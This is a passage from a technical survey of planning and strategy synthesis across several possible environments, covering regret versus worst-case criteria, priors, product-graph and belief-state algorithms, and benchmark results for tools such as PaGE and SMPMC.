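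But a strategy with the smaller regret can still risk a large loss. If the bold strategy lost 90 instead of 1 in environment 2, its largest regret would be 90, still below the cautious strategy's 100, so a designer who minimises regret would choose the bold strategy over the cautious one. If a loss of 90 means that the robot is destroyed, the designer may prefer the cautious strategy, which is also the choice that maximises the worst-case value. A worst-case value is also easier to use as a promise. A user can understand "at least 2/3 in every environment" on its own, but needs to know what is possible to make sense of "at most 1/3 below the best possible".

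Regret also depends on options that nobody chooses. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner who can build any of three projects, X, Y and Z, and who minimises regret by building only Y. If nobody had proposed Z, the same planner would have built both X and Y. Including Z raises the best possible result in some scenarios, which changes the regret of the other options. A company could exploit this by submitting a proposal only to influence the choice among the others. This risk is practical because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to choose which parts of its network to reinforce. An option's worst-case value does not depend on which other options are proposed.

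If V*(E) is the same in every environment, regret is a constant minus the reward, so the strategy with the highest worst-case reward also has the smallest worst-case regret. This holds for every problem in which an agent that knew its environment could always succeed, such as the original two-doors problem.

### The case for a prior

Both criteria let a designer avoid assigning probabilities, but they make the list of environments more important. Anderson and Zachary show that, under certain convexity conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the decision of a planner who adjusts n quantities. A planner who avoids probabilities because they seem arbitrary may therefore end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios.

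Another objection is that an agent may want to abandon a worst-case strategy after making an observation. Suppose the player in the one-draw game believes (1/4, 3/4) but adopts the worst-case strategy of naming the card they draw. If they draw card 1, their belief becomes (2/5, 3/5), so they would rather name card 2. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call this *dynamic inconsistency* and show that it can affect both worst-case criteria. Each criterion leads to a strategy that is optimal for some "least favourable" prior, and the strategy remains optimal after an observation for someone who holds that prior. In the one-draw game, even odds are such a prior, but this player does not believe them. The guarantee still holds if a machine simply executes the strategy, but not if an operator overrides it after seeing the card.

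A designer who maximises the prior average does not have this problem, because the best strategy under a prior is still the best after updating the prior by Bayes' rule. The designer also doesn't have to choose between reward and regret. As Lim and Park point out, the average of V*(E) does not depend on the strategy, so the strategies with the highest average reward also have the lowest average regret. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) accepts that this approach may be compelling if the prior is credible, and calls maximising the worst-case result "intentionally ultra-conservative".

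A credible prior is hard to find. Designers often default to equal probabilities, but the weight this gives each environment depends on how they write the list. If the list contains nine slightly different versions of one environment and a single version of another, the first gets 90% of the weight. Small errors in the prior do limited harm. Bordais and Raskin prove that the prior value changes by at most half the sum of the changes in the individual probabilities. If the true prior is (0.35, 0.65) and the designer used (0.25, 0.75), the value differs by at most 0.1, and the chosen strategy falls short of the best one by at most 0.2. A large error can do much more harm, as it does to the player who always names card 2 when card 1 is the duplicate.

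Even a correct prior can lead to a strategy the designer would not want. In another table from Dennis and colleagues, one strategy earns 75 in all five environments, which counts as success. Five other strategies each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different environment. Whatever the prior, at least one of these five has an average of 80 or more, so a designer who maximises the average reward picks a strategy that fails in one environment. Maximising the average probability of success instead would avoid this.

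A designer with partial information can combine the two approaches by allowing a range of priors and maximising the lowest average over that range. Suppose the player in the one-draw game knows only that card 2 is the duplicate with probability at least 3/4. Always naming card 2 then guarantees an average of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for naming the card they drew. This criterion is the worst-case value if the range includes every possible prior, and the prior average if the range contains only one.

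## Computing a strategy when the environments are deterministic

In a deterministic environment, a strategy without randomness produces exactly one run. If the environment set is a list of k deterministic environments, the strategy produces k runs, and a designer can search for all of them together. Each run must satisfy the goal, and the agent must take the same action in environments it cannot yet tell apart. De Giacomo and colleagues reduce this problem to finding a loop in a large graph.

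### Running k copies in parallel

Imagine k copies of the agent, with copy i acting in environment i. The *product* is a graph in which each state describes all the copies at once. It records:

- the current state of every environment
- the current state of a goal tracker for every copy
- a relation ≡, where i ≡ j means that environments i and j have produced the same observation history so far

At each step, the search picks a vector of k actions (a₁, ..., aₖ), one for each copy, and follows three rules:

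1. If i ≡ j, then aᵢ = aⱼ.
2. Environment i moves to the state that follows from its current state and aᵢ, and tracker i registers what happened there.
3. After the step, i ≡ j holds only if it held before and environments i and j now give the same observation.

Without the knock, the two-doors example has four vectors of "left" and "right". The rooms look the same, so rule 1 permits only (left, left) and (right, right), and each of these sends one copy into the pit. If the agent can knock, the vector (knock, knock) produces two different sounds. This removes the pair from ≡, so the search can then pick (left, right).

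The goal tracker is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite run if the automaton can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For the goal "visit A and B again and again and never die", three tracker states are enough: waiting for A, waiting for B, and having just seen B, which is the accepting state. The tracker has no next state after a death, so the search abandons that path. Each copy has its own tracker, and the trackers could follow different goals.

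The search looks for a lasso, which is a path from the initial state of the product to some state w, followed by a loop from w back to w. The loop must pass through an accepting state of every tracker, though not necessarily at the same step. Repeating the loop for ever satisfies the goal in all k environments.

Determinism also makes the goal easier to handle. A Büchi automaton for an LTL formula may allow several next states at a given step. When the environment can react freely, synthesis usually has to replace this automaton with a deterministic one, which takes a lot of computation. Here each copy has only one run, so the search can choose the automaton's next state together with the actions.

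### The cars and the Wumpus

The example with two railway grids and a Wumpus world shows the whole procedure. Cell 12 means row 1, column 2.

- **Grid 1** has two rows of four cells. The car starts at A in cell 11, and B is cell 24. The train alternates between cells 13 and 23, starting in 13. With eight positions for the car and two for the train, there are 16 states.
- **Grid 2** has the same size. The car starts at A in cell 21, and B is again cell 24. The train starts in cell 22 and runs through 12 and 13 to 14 and back.
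- **The Wumpus world** has three rows of four cells. The hero starts at A in cell 11, and B is cell 34, which contains gold. The monster is in cell 31 and the pit in cell 23.

The agent can wait or move in four directions, as long as it stays on the grid. Its sensor reports "posA" at A, "danger" near a threat, "dead" after an accident and "nil" otherwise. The sensor cannot detect B, so it reports "nil" there too. The agent is not allowed to wait after "danger".

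A strategy without memory fails even in grid 1 alone. If its rule for "posA" is to wait, the car never leaves A. If the rule is to go east, the car reaches cell 12 and observes "nil". Going east again leads to a crash in cell 13, going west leads back to A, and waiting keeps the car in cell 12. Going south leads to cell 22, where the observation is again "nil" but the car can't go further south. If the car leaves A by going south, the rule "go east after nil" takes it into cell 23 just as the train arrives, and no other rule gets it to B.

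With memory, the agent can solve the problem in all three environments. In the three starting cells, the only actions available everywhere are going east and waiting. De Giacomo and colleagues give a run that starts by going east. The table shows its first steps, always in the order grid 1, grid 2, Wumpus world:

| Step | Car and train in grid 1 | Car and train in grid 2 | Hero | Observations | Next actions | Same history so far |
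|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 13 | 21, 22 | 11 | posA, posA, posA | east, east, east | all three |
| 1 | 12, 23 | 22, 12 | 12 | nil, danger, nil | wait, east, wait | grid 1 and Wumpus |
| 2 | 12, 13 | 23, 13 | 12 | nil, nil, nil | east, east, east | grid 1 and Wumpus |
| 3 | 13, 23 | 24, 14 | 13 | danger, nil, danger | east, west, east | grid 1 and Wumpus |
| 4 | 14, 13 | 23, 13 | 14 | nil, nil, nil | south, west, south | grid 1 and Wumpus |
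| 5 | 24, 23 | 22, 12 | 24 | nil, danger, danger | north, west, south | none |

At step 1, the car in grid 1 must wait because the train is about to return to cell 13. The hero could safely go on, but it must wait too because its history is the same as the car's. At step 2 all three observations are "nil", but the agent can still tell grid 2 apart because it remembers the earlier "danger". It can tell grid 1 from the Wumpus world only at step 5, when the car and the hero have both moved to cell 24. In grid 1 this cell is B, where the agent observes "nil", while in the Wumpus world it is next to the pit. The agent cannot detect that the car has reached B, but this does not matter for the goal.

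The published run stops here, but it is easy to complete. The car in grid 1 goes north and then west three times, reaching A at step 9. The hero goes south to the gold and returns to A at step 11. If the train in grid 2 turns back at cell 22, the car there reaches A at step 6 and again, after a second round trip, at step 12. If the other two copies wait at A until step 12, all three environments are then back in their initial states. Repeating the same actions returns the product at step 17 to its state at step 5, so the loop has 12 steps. Each copy visits both A and B during the loop.

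The resulting finite-state strategy tests the environment only twice. It goes east and checks for "danger", which identifies grid 2. Otherwise it waits, goes east twice and south once, and checks for "danger" again, which separates the Wumpus world from grid 1. Once it has identified the environment, it follows a fixed cycle of moves for that environment.

### Why the search finds a strategy whenever one exists

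De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a strategy for all k environments exists exactly when the product contains a suitable lasso.

Suppose first that some strategy σ works and is run in all the environments at once. If i ≡ j, the two histories are equal, so σ gives the same action in both and rule 1 holds. Every run satisfies the goal, so every tracker can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The product has finitely many states, so this infinite run visits some state w infinitely often. Between two visits to w that are far enough apart, every tracker passes through an accepting state. The path to the first of these two visits and the path from there to the second form a lasso.

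For the other direction, given a lasso, we define σ(h) for each observation history h by choosing an environment that produces h along the lasso and taking the action of its copy at that point. If several environments produce h, they are still related by ≡, so their actions agree by rule 1. If none does, h cannot occur, and σ(h) can be any action. In each environment, σ then reproduces the run of the corresponding copy, which satisfies the goal.

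The proof also shows that finite memory is enough. Even if the original strategy used its whole unbounded history, a lasso exists, and the strategy built from it only has to remember its position on the lasso and which environments are still possible. A lasso with n positions and k environments needs at most n × k memory states. The example has 17 positions and three environments, so 51 memory states suffice. Finite memory is not always enough when the environments involve chance, as in Raskin's example, where no finite-memory strategy achieved the best result.

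### Decision trees that end in loops

By rule 3, the relation ≡ can lose pairs but never regain them. Each loss splits a group of environments that looked the same, and k environments allow at most k − 1 splits. A strategy for ten environments therefore separates some of them at no more than nine points, however long it runs.

The relation must also stay the same throughout a loop of the product, because the loop ends with the relation it started with and a lost pair cannot return. The strategy therefore has the shape of a decision tree in which every branch ends in a loop. The agent learns nothing more about its environment after it enters a loop.

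If several environments remain possible at the end of a branch, one sequence of actions has to work in all of them. For example, an agent may be in a corridor of either four or six cells. It starts at the left end, has no sensor and stays in place if it walks into a wall. It has to visit both ends again and again. Repeating "five steps right, five steps left" works in both corridors, although the agent never learns which one it is in.

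### The size of the product

The number of combined states is the product of the sizes of the environments. Ten environments with 16 states each have 16¹⁰ combined states, or about 1.1 trillion. Adding a three-state goal tracker for each copy multiplies this by 59,049. The relation multiplies it by up to 115,975, the number of ways to divide ten environments into groups.

Memory is less of a problem than time, because the search can generate states as it reaches them instead of storing the whole graph, and one state of this product fits in 77 bits. Rule 1 also limits the choices early on. With five actions, there are only five vectors while all ten environments look the same, but almost ten million once they have all separated.

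Hu and De Giacomo had already used action vectors and the same kind of relation for goals that require only reaching a certain state. They added a "stop" action, which a copy may take only in a goal state. The product is then an ordinary planning problem with a single initial state and no observations, which a standard planner can solve.

Two years later, Hu and De Giacomo avoided the product in *A Generic Technique for Synthesizing Bounded Finite-State Controllers* by searching directly for a strategy with few memory states. Their program starts with an empty table of rules and simulates the agent from each possible initial state. When the table has no rule for the current memory state and observation, the program guesses an action and the next memory state. It keeps these rules for the remaining simulations, so the agent acts the same way after the same history. If a simulation reaches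 a dead end or repeats itself before reaching the goal, the program goes back and changes a guess.

This worked well when a small strategy existed. On one problem in a 4 × 4 hall, the program found a strategy with four memory states in 0.21 seconds, whereas an earlier method by Bonet, Palacios and Geffner took 5,730 seconds on a slower machine. The program took another 1.86 seconds to prove that fewer memory states would not be enough. However, the designer has to set a limit on the memory, and a failed search rules out only strategies within that limit. Hu and De Giacomo also expected that their solver might fail on very large state spaces.

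### When the environment can make choices

The product works because each environment has one current state. If an action can have several results, each way of fixing all the results amounts to a separate deterministic environment, and there may be infinitely many. An algorithm can instead track the set of states the run might be in. After each action, it collects all the possible next states and removes those that do not match the observation.

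This set can grow, unlike the set of environments that remain possible. For example, if a target moves one position left or right at every step, an agent that knows the target is at position 3 of 5 knows only that it will be at 2 or 4 one step later. With 16 states there are 65,535 non-empty sets of states, and the number roughly doubles with each additional state.

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) reduces the work by storing only the largest sets of states from which the agent can win without knowing which state it is in. A strategy that wins when three states are possible also wins when only two of them are, so the algorithm doesn't need to list the smaller sets.

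Goals on finite runs are easier to handle. LTLf is a version of LTL for runs that end, so it suits tasks that an agent can complete. In *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (2016), De Giacomo and Vardi study LTLf for an agent that sees only some of the environment's inputs. They compare two methods of building a deterministic automaton that reads only what the agent can observe. The methods differ in how they remove the hidden inputs.

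The first method translates the goal into a deterministic automaton and tracks the set of states the automaton could be in, depending on the hidden inputs. Planning researchers call this set a *belief state*, although it contains no probabilities. The agent may stop when every state in the set is accepting, because the goal then holds whatever the hidden inputs were.

The second method, *projection*, starts from the negation of the goal:

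1. Build an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the goal. It may have several possible next states.
2. Erase the hidden inputs from it. The automaton now accepts an observable run if some values of the hidden inputs would violate the goal.
3. Make the automaton deterministic and swap accepting and non-accepting states. It now accepts an observable run exactly if the goal holds for all values of the hidden inputs.

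In the worst case, the belief-state method increases the size exponentially three times: when it translates the formula, when it makes the automaton deterministic, and when it forms the sets. Projection causes only two such increases because one step handles both the automaton's choices and the hidden inputs.

Either method leaves a game in which the agent tries to reach an accepting state. The algorithm starts with a list of the accepting states and repeatedly adds every state where the agent has an action that leads to a listed state, whatever the environment does. Goals on infinite runs require solving a harder type of game and making automata on infinite runs deterministic, for which De Giacomo and Vardi found no good algorithms.

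### What happened in practice

Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, implemented both methods and added a third. In the third method, the designer writes "for all values of the hidden inputs, the goal holds" as a formula in a more expressive logic, monadic second-order logic (MSO). An existing tool called Mona then builds the smallest deterministic automaton for it. They tested the methods on three games:

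- In *Moving Target*, the agent guesses the position of a hidden target on a line. The target must move to a neighbouring position at every step. With three positions, guessing the middle twice always works, because a target that was at either end must move to the middle.
- In *Coin Game*, the agent flips one coin at a time in a circle and learns how it landed. The environment may then secretly swap the two neighbouring coins. The agent wins when all the coins show heads. With an even number of coins, it can first turn all the even-numbered coins to heads and then the odd-numbered ones. The swaps in the first phase affect only odd-numbered coins, and those in the second phase only exchange heads for heads.
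- In *Private Peek*, two players slide plates with holes in and out of a box, and the first to see through wins. The agent can't see half of its opponent's plates.

Projection has a better worst-case bound than the other older method, but it performed worst overall. Its advantage depends on the deterministic automaton being much larger than the nondeterministic one, and in these games the deterministic automaton was the same size or slightly smaller. Projection also produced a less efficient representation of the game, and it failed on most of the larger Private Peek problems.

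The MSO method had most difficulty building its automaton, which it could not do for more than eight positions in Moving Target or six coins in Coin Game. The other methods built their initial automata for up to ten coins but could not solve the resulting games for more than five, whereas the MSO method managed six. Once it had built an automaton, the MSO method computed a strategy faster than the others. Over both phases together, it was slightly slower than they were on Moving Target and much faster on the other two games.

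The difference comes partly from how the methods encode states. The older methods use one yes-or-no variable per automaton state to record whether it belongs to the current set, so an automaton with 1,000 states needs 1,000 variables. The MSO method has already dealt with the hidden inputs, so it needs only enough variables to number its automaton's states, and 20 are enough for a million states. Tabajara and Vardi recommend choosing the method according to the problem and describe their work as a first step towards practical use. Six coins was a low maximum, given that each test was allowed eight hours and 32 GB of memory.

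Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) raised that limit in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* by combining stages that the earlier tools performed separately. After every step, their tool rewrites the goal into what the agent still has to achieve. If a hidden input could have had either value, the agent must achieve what remains in both cases, so the tool joins the two requirements with "and".

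One of their examples has a hidden input u, a visible input i and an output o that the agent sets after seeing i. If u is on at the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step. An agent that sees u can always finish in one step, but an agent that doesn't see u has to meet both requirements. If i is on, it can meet both in one step by turning o on. If i is off, it needs two steps, with o off at the first and on at the second.

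The tool treats two combined requirements as the same state if they are logically equivalent with each temporal part treated as a single variable. This avoids the third exponential increase in the belief-state method. The tool also solves the game while it builds the automaton, so it can stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy.

On the three games from 2020, the tool by Alon and colleagues was 28 to 127 times faster in total running time than the best earlier tool. On four families of problems from a synthesis competition, in which they hid half of the inputs at random, it was about 5 to almost 7,900 times faster and solved many problems on which the earlier tools ran out of time or memory. Solving the game during construction made the tool 17 times faster on Coin Game but only about 1.2 times faster on the other two 2020 games, so most of the gain on those two came from the new way of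 building the automaton.

A designer with a list of deterministic environments can also use such a tool, provided the goal concerns finite runs. Hidden inputs can select the actual environment at the first step, and the formula describes how each environment behaves. Four yes-or-no inputs are enough to select one of ten environments.

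## Computing a strategy when the environments involve chance

In a multi-environment MDP, a strategy can produce many runs in one environment, so a designer cannot just search for one run per environment. The algorithms instead track what the agent may have learned. The knowledge set is enough for almost-sure success. Limit-sure success also depends on statistics, and success probabilities below 1 depend on beliefs.

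### Transitions that rule out an environment

A transition from state s to state s′ under action a is *revealing* if it is possible in some of the remaining environments and impossible in others. An agent that observes such a transition can remove from its knowledge set every environment in which the transition has probability 0.

Raskin gives an example with two environments, A and B. In the starting state s, action a leads to state t in A and to state u in B. Both t and u lead to state v, where the agent must choose between a and b. Action b reaches the target in A and a dead end in B, and action a does the opposite. The agent would face the two-doors problem in v if it remembered only its current state, but it always succeeds if it remembers whether it came through t or u.

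The algorithm builds this memory into the model by pairing each state with a knowledge set. The run starts in (s, {A, B}) and continues to (t, {A}) or (u, {B}). State v splits into (v, {A}), where b is right, and (v, {B}), where a is right. A model with n states and k environments has at most n × (2ᵏ − 1) such pairs. The example has 18, of which only nine can occur.

Algorithms for ordinary MDPs can then solve this product, starting with the smallest knowledge sets. If only one environment remains, the problem is already an ordinary MDP. For a larger set, Chatterjee and colleagues use the results for the smaller ones:

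1. Replace each revealing transition by a win if the agent can succeed almost surely from the pair it leads to, and by a loss otherwise.
2. For each remaining environment separately, find the states from which some strategy succeeds almost surely.
3. Keep only the states that qualify in all the environments, and remove every action that could lead out of them in any environment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

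From the remaining states, the agent can rotate through the strategies for the different environments, following each for a while, until one succeeds. Suppose action a reaches the target with probability 1/2 in environment A and does nothing in environment B, while action b does nothing in A and reaches the target with probability 1/2 in B. Alternating between a and b succeeds almost surely in both. If the algorithm merged A and B into a single MDP, repeating a would look like a solution, even though it would never succeed in B.

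The exact probabilities do not matter here, so if two environments allow the same transitions and differ only in how likely those transitions are, the algorithm can delete one.

### Little memory for the algorithm, much for the agent

Each revealing transition the agent observes permanently rules out at least one environment. With 30 environments there are more than a billion possible knowledge sets, but a single run passes through at most 30 of them.

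Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, save memory by using the fact that the set of possible environments never grows. Their recursive algorithm starts with the full set and calls itself for every smaller set that a revealing transition can lead to. Each call returns only a list of winning states and discards the rest of its work. The algorithm therefore never has more than k unfinished calls in memory, although it may solve the same knowledge set many times. This would not work for the moving target in the previous section, because the set of possible states there can grow again and the recursion might never end.

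The algorithm can decide whether a strategy exists even when the strategy is too large for it to store. In an example by van der Vegt and colleagues, 2n environments are arranged in n pairs. The agent first makes n observations, each of which rules out one member of a pair. It then has n guesses and succeeds if one of them names the actual environment. Exactly n environments remain, so it has to guess all of them, which requires remembering the result of every observation. This takes at least 2ⁿ memory states, or 1,024 for 20 environments.

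### Gathering statistics before committing

In the earlier example with action c, the agent stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. It can either stay or move to state 2 in both environments, so the knowledge set remains {A, B} however often it plays c. The algorithm for almost-sure success removes the final actions a and b because each can lead to a dead end. Without them, the agent can no longer reach the target.

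For limit-sure success, the algorithm looks for regions where the agent can collect data safely. An *end component* is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is *common* if this holds in all the remaining environments, and *distinguishing* if some transition inside it has different probabilities in different environments. States 1 and 2, with action c and the move back, form an end component that is both common and distinguishing.

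In such a region, the agent can try the distinguishing transition N times and compare its frequency with the midpoint between the two known probabilities. Raskin and Sankur use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the guess is wrong with a probability of at most ε if

N ≥ 2 ln(1/ε) / η²,

where η is the difference between the probabilities. Here η = 1/3, as in the three-card game, so 83 trials are again enough for an error of 1%. Only the moves from state 1 count as trials, and the agent needs an extra step to return each time it lands in state 2. On average, 83 trials therefore take about 111 steps in A and 138 in B. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.51, the formula would require about 92,000 trials. To decide whether limit-sure success is possible, however, the algorithm only has to know that the probabilities differ.

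When there are more than two environments, a distinguishing transition divides them into groups. If its probability is 0.5 in A and B and 0.8 in C, the agent can tell C apart from A and B. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed limit-surely from the region exactly when it can do so for each group separately. The algorithm therefore calls itself on {A, B} and on {C}, and marks the region as winning if both calls succeed.

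### When staying in place is evidence

An agent can also learn from a region that is an end component in only some of the environments. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, repeating action a moves the agent back and forth between two states. In A, each round trip has some chance of reaching a state that counts as success, but in B, action a never leads out of the two states. Action b leads to success in B but can lead to a dead end in A.

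A round trip is possible in both environments, so no single one rules out A. But if the chance of escaping in A is 10% per round, the probability that the agent is still inside after 44 rounds is 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%. A good strategy is to repeat a for 44 rounds and then, if the agent is still inside, switch to b. This always succeeds in B and succeeds with probability at least 99% in A.

How long the agent must wait depends on the model. Raskin and Sankur prove a general bound of about n × ln ε / ln(1 − pⁿ) steps, where n is the number of states and p the smallest positive probability. For six states, p = 0.1 and ε = 1%, this is about 28 million steps. The bound is so large because it also covers models in which the agent escapes only after several unlikely moves in a row.

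The order in which the agent tests the environments matters, because trying b first could ruin its chances in A, while trying a first only delays it in B. So once the algorithm has dealt with the revealing transitions and the distinguishing regions, it looks for an environment E that the agent can safely test first. From the state where the test begins, the agent must be able to succeed almost surely in E without leaving the states from which limit-sure success is possible in all the other environments. If E is the actual environment, the test almost certainly succeeds. If the test goes on too long without success, the agent discards E and can still succeed in the rest. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that limit-sure success is possible exactly when the agent can almost surely reach a state where such a test can begin.

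Each discarded environment adds a small risk of error. With ten environments, the agent discards at most nine, so keeping each risk below 0.1% keeps the total below 1%.

### Approximating success probabilities below 1

When the worst-case value is below 1, as it is in many problems, the designer wants to know how high it is. According to Raskin, it is an open question whether any algorithm can decide exactly if the value is at least a given threshold λ, even when the goal is only to reach a target. The known algorithms allow a tolerance ε. They answer yes if the value is at least λ, no if it is at most λ − ε, and may answer either way in between.

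Bordais and Raskin start with a prior over the environments. The agent's belief can then take infinitely many values as observations come in, and their algorithm reduces these to a finite number.

It does so partly by dropping unlikely environments. Similar beliefs have similar values, as explained in the discussion of priors. If an environment has probability η, removing it and rescaling the other probabilities changes the value by at most η. For example, an agent with the belief (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) can ignore the third environment and lose at most 0.005 in value.

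The algorithm can also skip every move that carries no information. If a transition has the same probability in all the environments that the agent still considers possible, Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged, no matter how many such transitions the agent makes. In the example with action c, each return from state 2 to state 1 is such a transition.

Informative moves nearly always make some environment unlikely after a while. In the same example, suppose the actual environment is A. Each trial then halves the odds of B with probability 2/3 and doubles them with probability 1/3. On a logarithmic scale, the odds fall by an average of one third of a halving per trial, so after 30 trials they have typically fallen by a factor of about 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

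Bordais and Raskin prove a similar result for every strategy. The agent's next action may depend on earlier results, in which case the trials are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, so they adapt its proof. They obtain a number m such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the belief in some environment falls to ε or below before the agent has made m informative moves. In the rare runs where this does not happen, the algorithm drops an environment anyway.

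The remaining problem is finite. Suppose the agent in the example starts with even odds and the algorithm drops any environment with a probability below 1%. The belief depends only on how many more times the agent has stayed than moved. Differences from −6 to 6 give 13 beliefs. At a difference of 7 in either direction, the less likely environment has a probability of 1/129 and the algorithm drops it, which adds two more beliefs, for a total of 15. Once the algorithm has dropped an environment, it treats success as certain, although the real probability is 128/129.

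In general, the algorithm is recursive. For each informative transition, it updates the belief and calls itself to compute the value v of continuing from there. It then replaces the transition by a win with probability v and a loss with probability 1 − v. The remaining transitions carry no information, so they form an ordinary MDP. The recursion ends when only one environment is left.

### From priors to the worst case

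The worst-case value equals the lowest prior value over all priors, so the designer can approximate it by running this algorithm on a grid of priors and taking the lowest result. Values between grid points cannot be much lower, because close priors have close values.

This example uses the card game with a single draw, but with different decks. In environment 1, three of the five cards are card 1, so naming the drawn card is right with probability 0.6. In environment 2, three of the four cards are card 2, so the same rule is right with probability 0.75. If b is the prior probability of environment 1, the prior value is the largest of b, 1 − b and 0.6b + 0.75(1 − b). With priors spaced 0.1 apart, the lowest value is 0.66, at b = 0.6. With a spacing of 0.01, it is 0.6525, at b = 0.65. The exact minimum is 15/23, or about 0.6522.

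With a spacing of 0.01, the grid has 101 priors for two environments and about 4.3 trillion for ten. The algorithm can test them one at a time, so a large grid takes a lot of time but little memory. For two environments, Bordais and Raskin avoid testing most of the grid. As b increases, the prior value falls to its minimum and then rises, so a search can close in on the minimum from both sides.

### Why the environment has to stay fixed

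No algorithm can approximate these values for POMDPs in general. Dropping an unlikely hidden state causes only a small loss there too, but if the hidden state keeps changing, the algorithm may have to drop states repeatedly, and over an infinite run the losses can add up without limit. In a multi-environment MDP with k environments, the algorithm drops at most k − 1 environments, so the total loss stays bounded.

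The key property is that an agent that knows the hidden part for certain will continue to know it. Bordais and Raskin show that any POMDP with this property can be converted into a multi-environment MDP with a prior, though the result may be exponentially larger. The hidden part may change, as long as the agent can keep track of it. For example, a hidden dial that advances one notch at every step has the property, because an agent that knows its current position can work out all later ones. A designer can test for the property quickly by checking every combination of state, action and observation.

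### The first practical test

Van der Vegt and colleagues built PaGE, the first tool made specifically for almost-sure success in multi-environment MDPs. It runs on Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models. PaGE explores only part of the product of states and knowledge sets, and solves that part twice. The first time, it counts all unexplored pairs as losses, so any pair that still wins is certain to win. The second time, it counts them as wins, so any pair that still loses is certain to lose. If the starting state is still undecided, PaGE explores further.

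When PaGE finds that a pair is winning, it also marks the same state as winning for every subset of the pair's knowledge set, without exploring those pairs.

To simplify the calculation, PaGE lets an opponent choose again among the remaining environments at every step. This cannot produce a false guarantee, but it can make PaGE miss solutions in models with loops. In the example where the agent alternates between a and b, the opponent could choose B whenever the agent takes a, and A whenever it takes b, so the agent would never reach the target.

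The researchers compared PaGE with two methods for POMDPs. The first explores the agent's possible beliefs. The second searches through larger and larger strategies using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The second method can find a strategy but cannot prove that none exists. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory.

The test problems were mostly small games:

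- In *Frogger*, the agent crosses a grid on which a car drives back and forth from an unknown starting position.
- In *Grid*, the agent must avoid a hidden hole, which it can sense from one cell away.
- In *Pacman*, the agent must get past a ghost that answers each of its four moves with a fixed but unknown move of its own. This gives 4⁴ = 256 environments. In *Catchman*, it must catch the ghost.
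- In *Mastermind*, the agent must guess a code of coloured balls.
- *Exponential* is the example above in which the strategy needs 2ⁿ memory states.

The table gives times in seconds for some of the solvable problems. By default, PaGE explores pairs with large knowledge sets first, and the researchers also tested the reverse order.

| Problem | Environments | States | PaGE, large sets first | PaGE, small sets first | Belief method | SAT method |
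|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger | 80 | 4,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | over time | 597.3 |
| Grid | 39 | 152 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 121.3 |
| Grid | 199 | 474 | out of memory | 6.4 | out of memory | over time |
| Pacman | 256 | 4,096 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 203.5 | over time |
| Catchman | 256 | 14,641 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 16.2 | over time |
| Mastermind | 81 | 31 | 128.1 | 653.5 | 250.4 | over time |
| Exponential | 24 | 51 | out of memory | over time | out of memory | over time |

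PaGE was faster than both older methods on most problems, though the belief method won on Catchman. The number of environments was a poor predictor of difficulty. PaGE solved Pacman with 256 environments in under half a minute, but no method solved Exponential with 24. The number of pairs PaGE had to explore was a much better predictor of its running time, and that number depended heavily on the order of exploration. On an unsolvable version of Exponential with 24 environments, PaGE proved in 8.3 seconds that no strategy exists using one order, but ran out of memory using the other.

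### Searching for simple strategies

A designer can avoid very large strategies by looking only for simple ones. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, search for strategies with no memory or a fixed amount, and can require that the strategy fit into a small decision tree. Their tool, SMPMC, handles both almost-sure success and thresholds on expected reward.

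SMPMC combines a logic solver with Storm. The solver fixes some of the strategy's choices, and Storm computes the best result the agent could get if it could make the other choices separately in each state. If even this result is too low, the solver rejects all strategies with those fixed choices in one step. When the solver has a complete strategy, the tool looks for an environment where the strategy fails. If there is one, the solver adds this failure to its constraints and keeps searching.

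With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, SMPMC solved 77 of 112 problems that required a decision tree working in every environment. A direct translation of the whole problem into logic, the only available comparison, solved 24. On 82 problems without the decision-tree requirement, SMPMC and an extended version of an older tool, PAYNT, solved 43 each, but 16 of these were different problems, so it makes sense for a designer to try both. When either search fails, a strategy with more memory may still exist.

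In one test problem, the agent has to collect four rocks whose positions on a 6 × 6 grid depend on the environment. The developers of an earlier method knew that a single strategy could solve it, but their program did not find one. SMPMC found one, a decision tree with only five nodes. The agent slips to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time, and the strategy uses these slips to spiral through the whole grid, so it collects all the rocks without working out which environment it is in.

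## Computing a strategy when the state is hidden as well

The team in the bird example doesn't know which expert is right and cannot see the exact population level. Its problem is a *multi-environment POMDP*, a finite set of POMDPs with the same actions and observations. Some researchers call this a hidden-model POMDP.

The agent can keep a separate belief about the hidden state for each environment. Suppose the population is equally likely to be low or middle, and a low population always looks low. Expert 1 thinks a middle population looks low 50% of the time, and expert 3 thinks it does so 40% of the time. If the team sees "low", Bayes' rule gives the middle level a probability of 1/3 if expert 1 is right and 2/7 if expert 3 is right. Without a prior over the experts, the team cannot combine these two probabilities. As before, an observation that is impossible in some environment rules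 that environment out.

The algorithms in the previous section relied on an agent knowing everything it needs once it has identified its environment. Here, even if the team knows which expert is right, it still cannot see how the population changes. The problem is undecidable if runs have no time limit, as it is for a single POMDP. The available methods therefore look only a few steps ahead, accept an approximation, or restrict the strategy's memory.

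### Letting an adversary choose the starting belief

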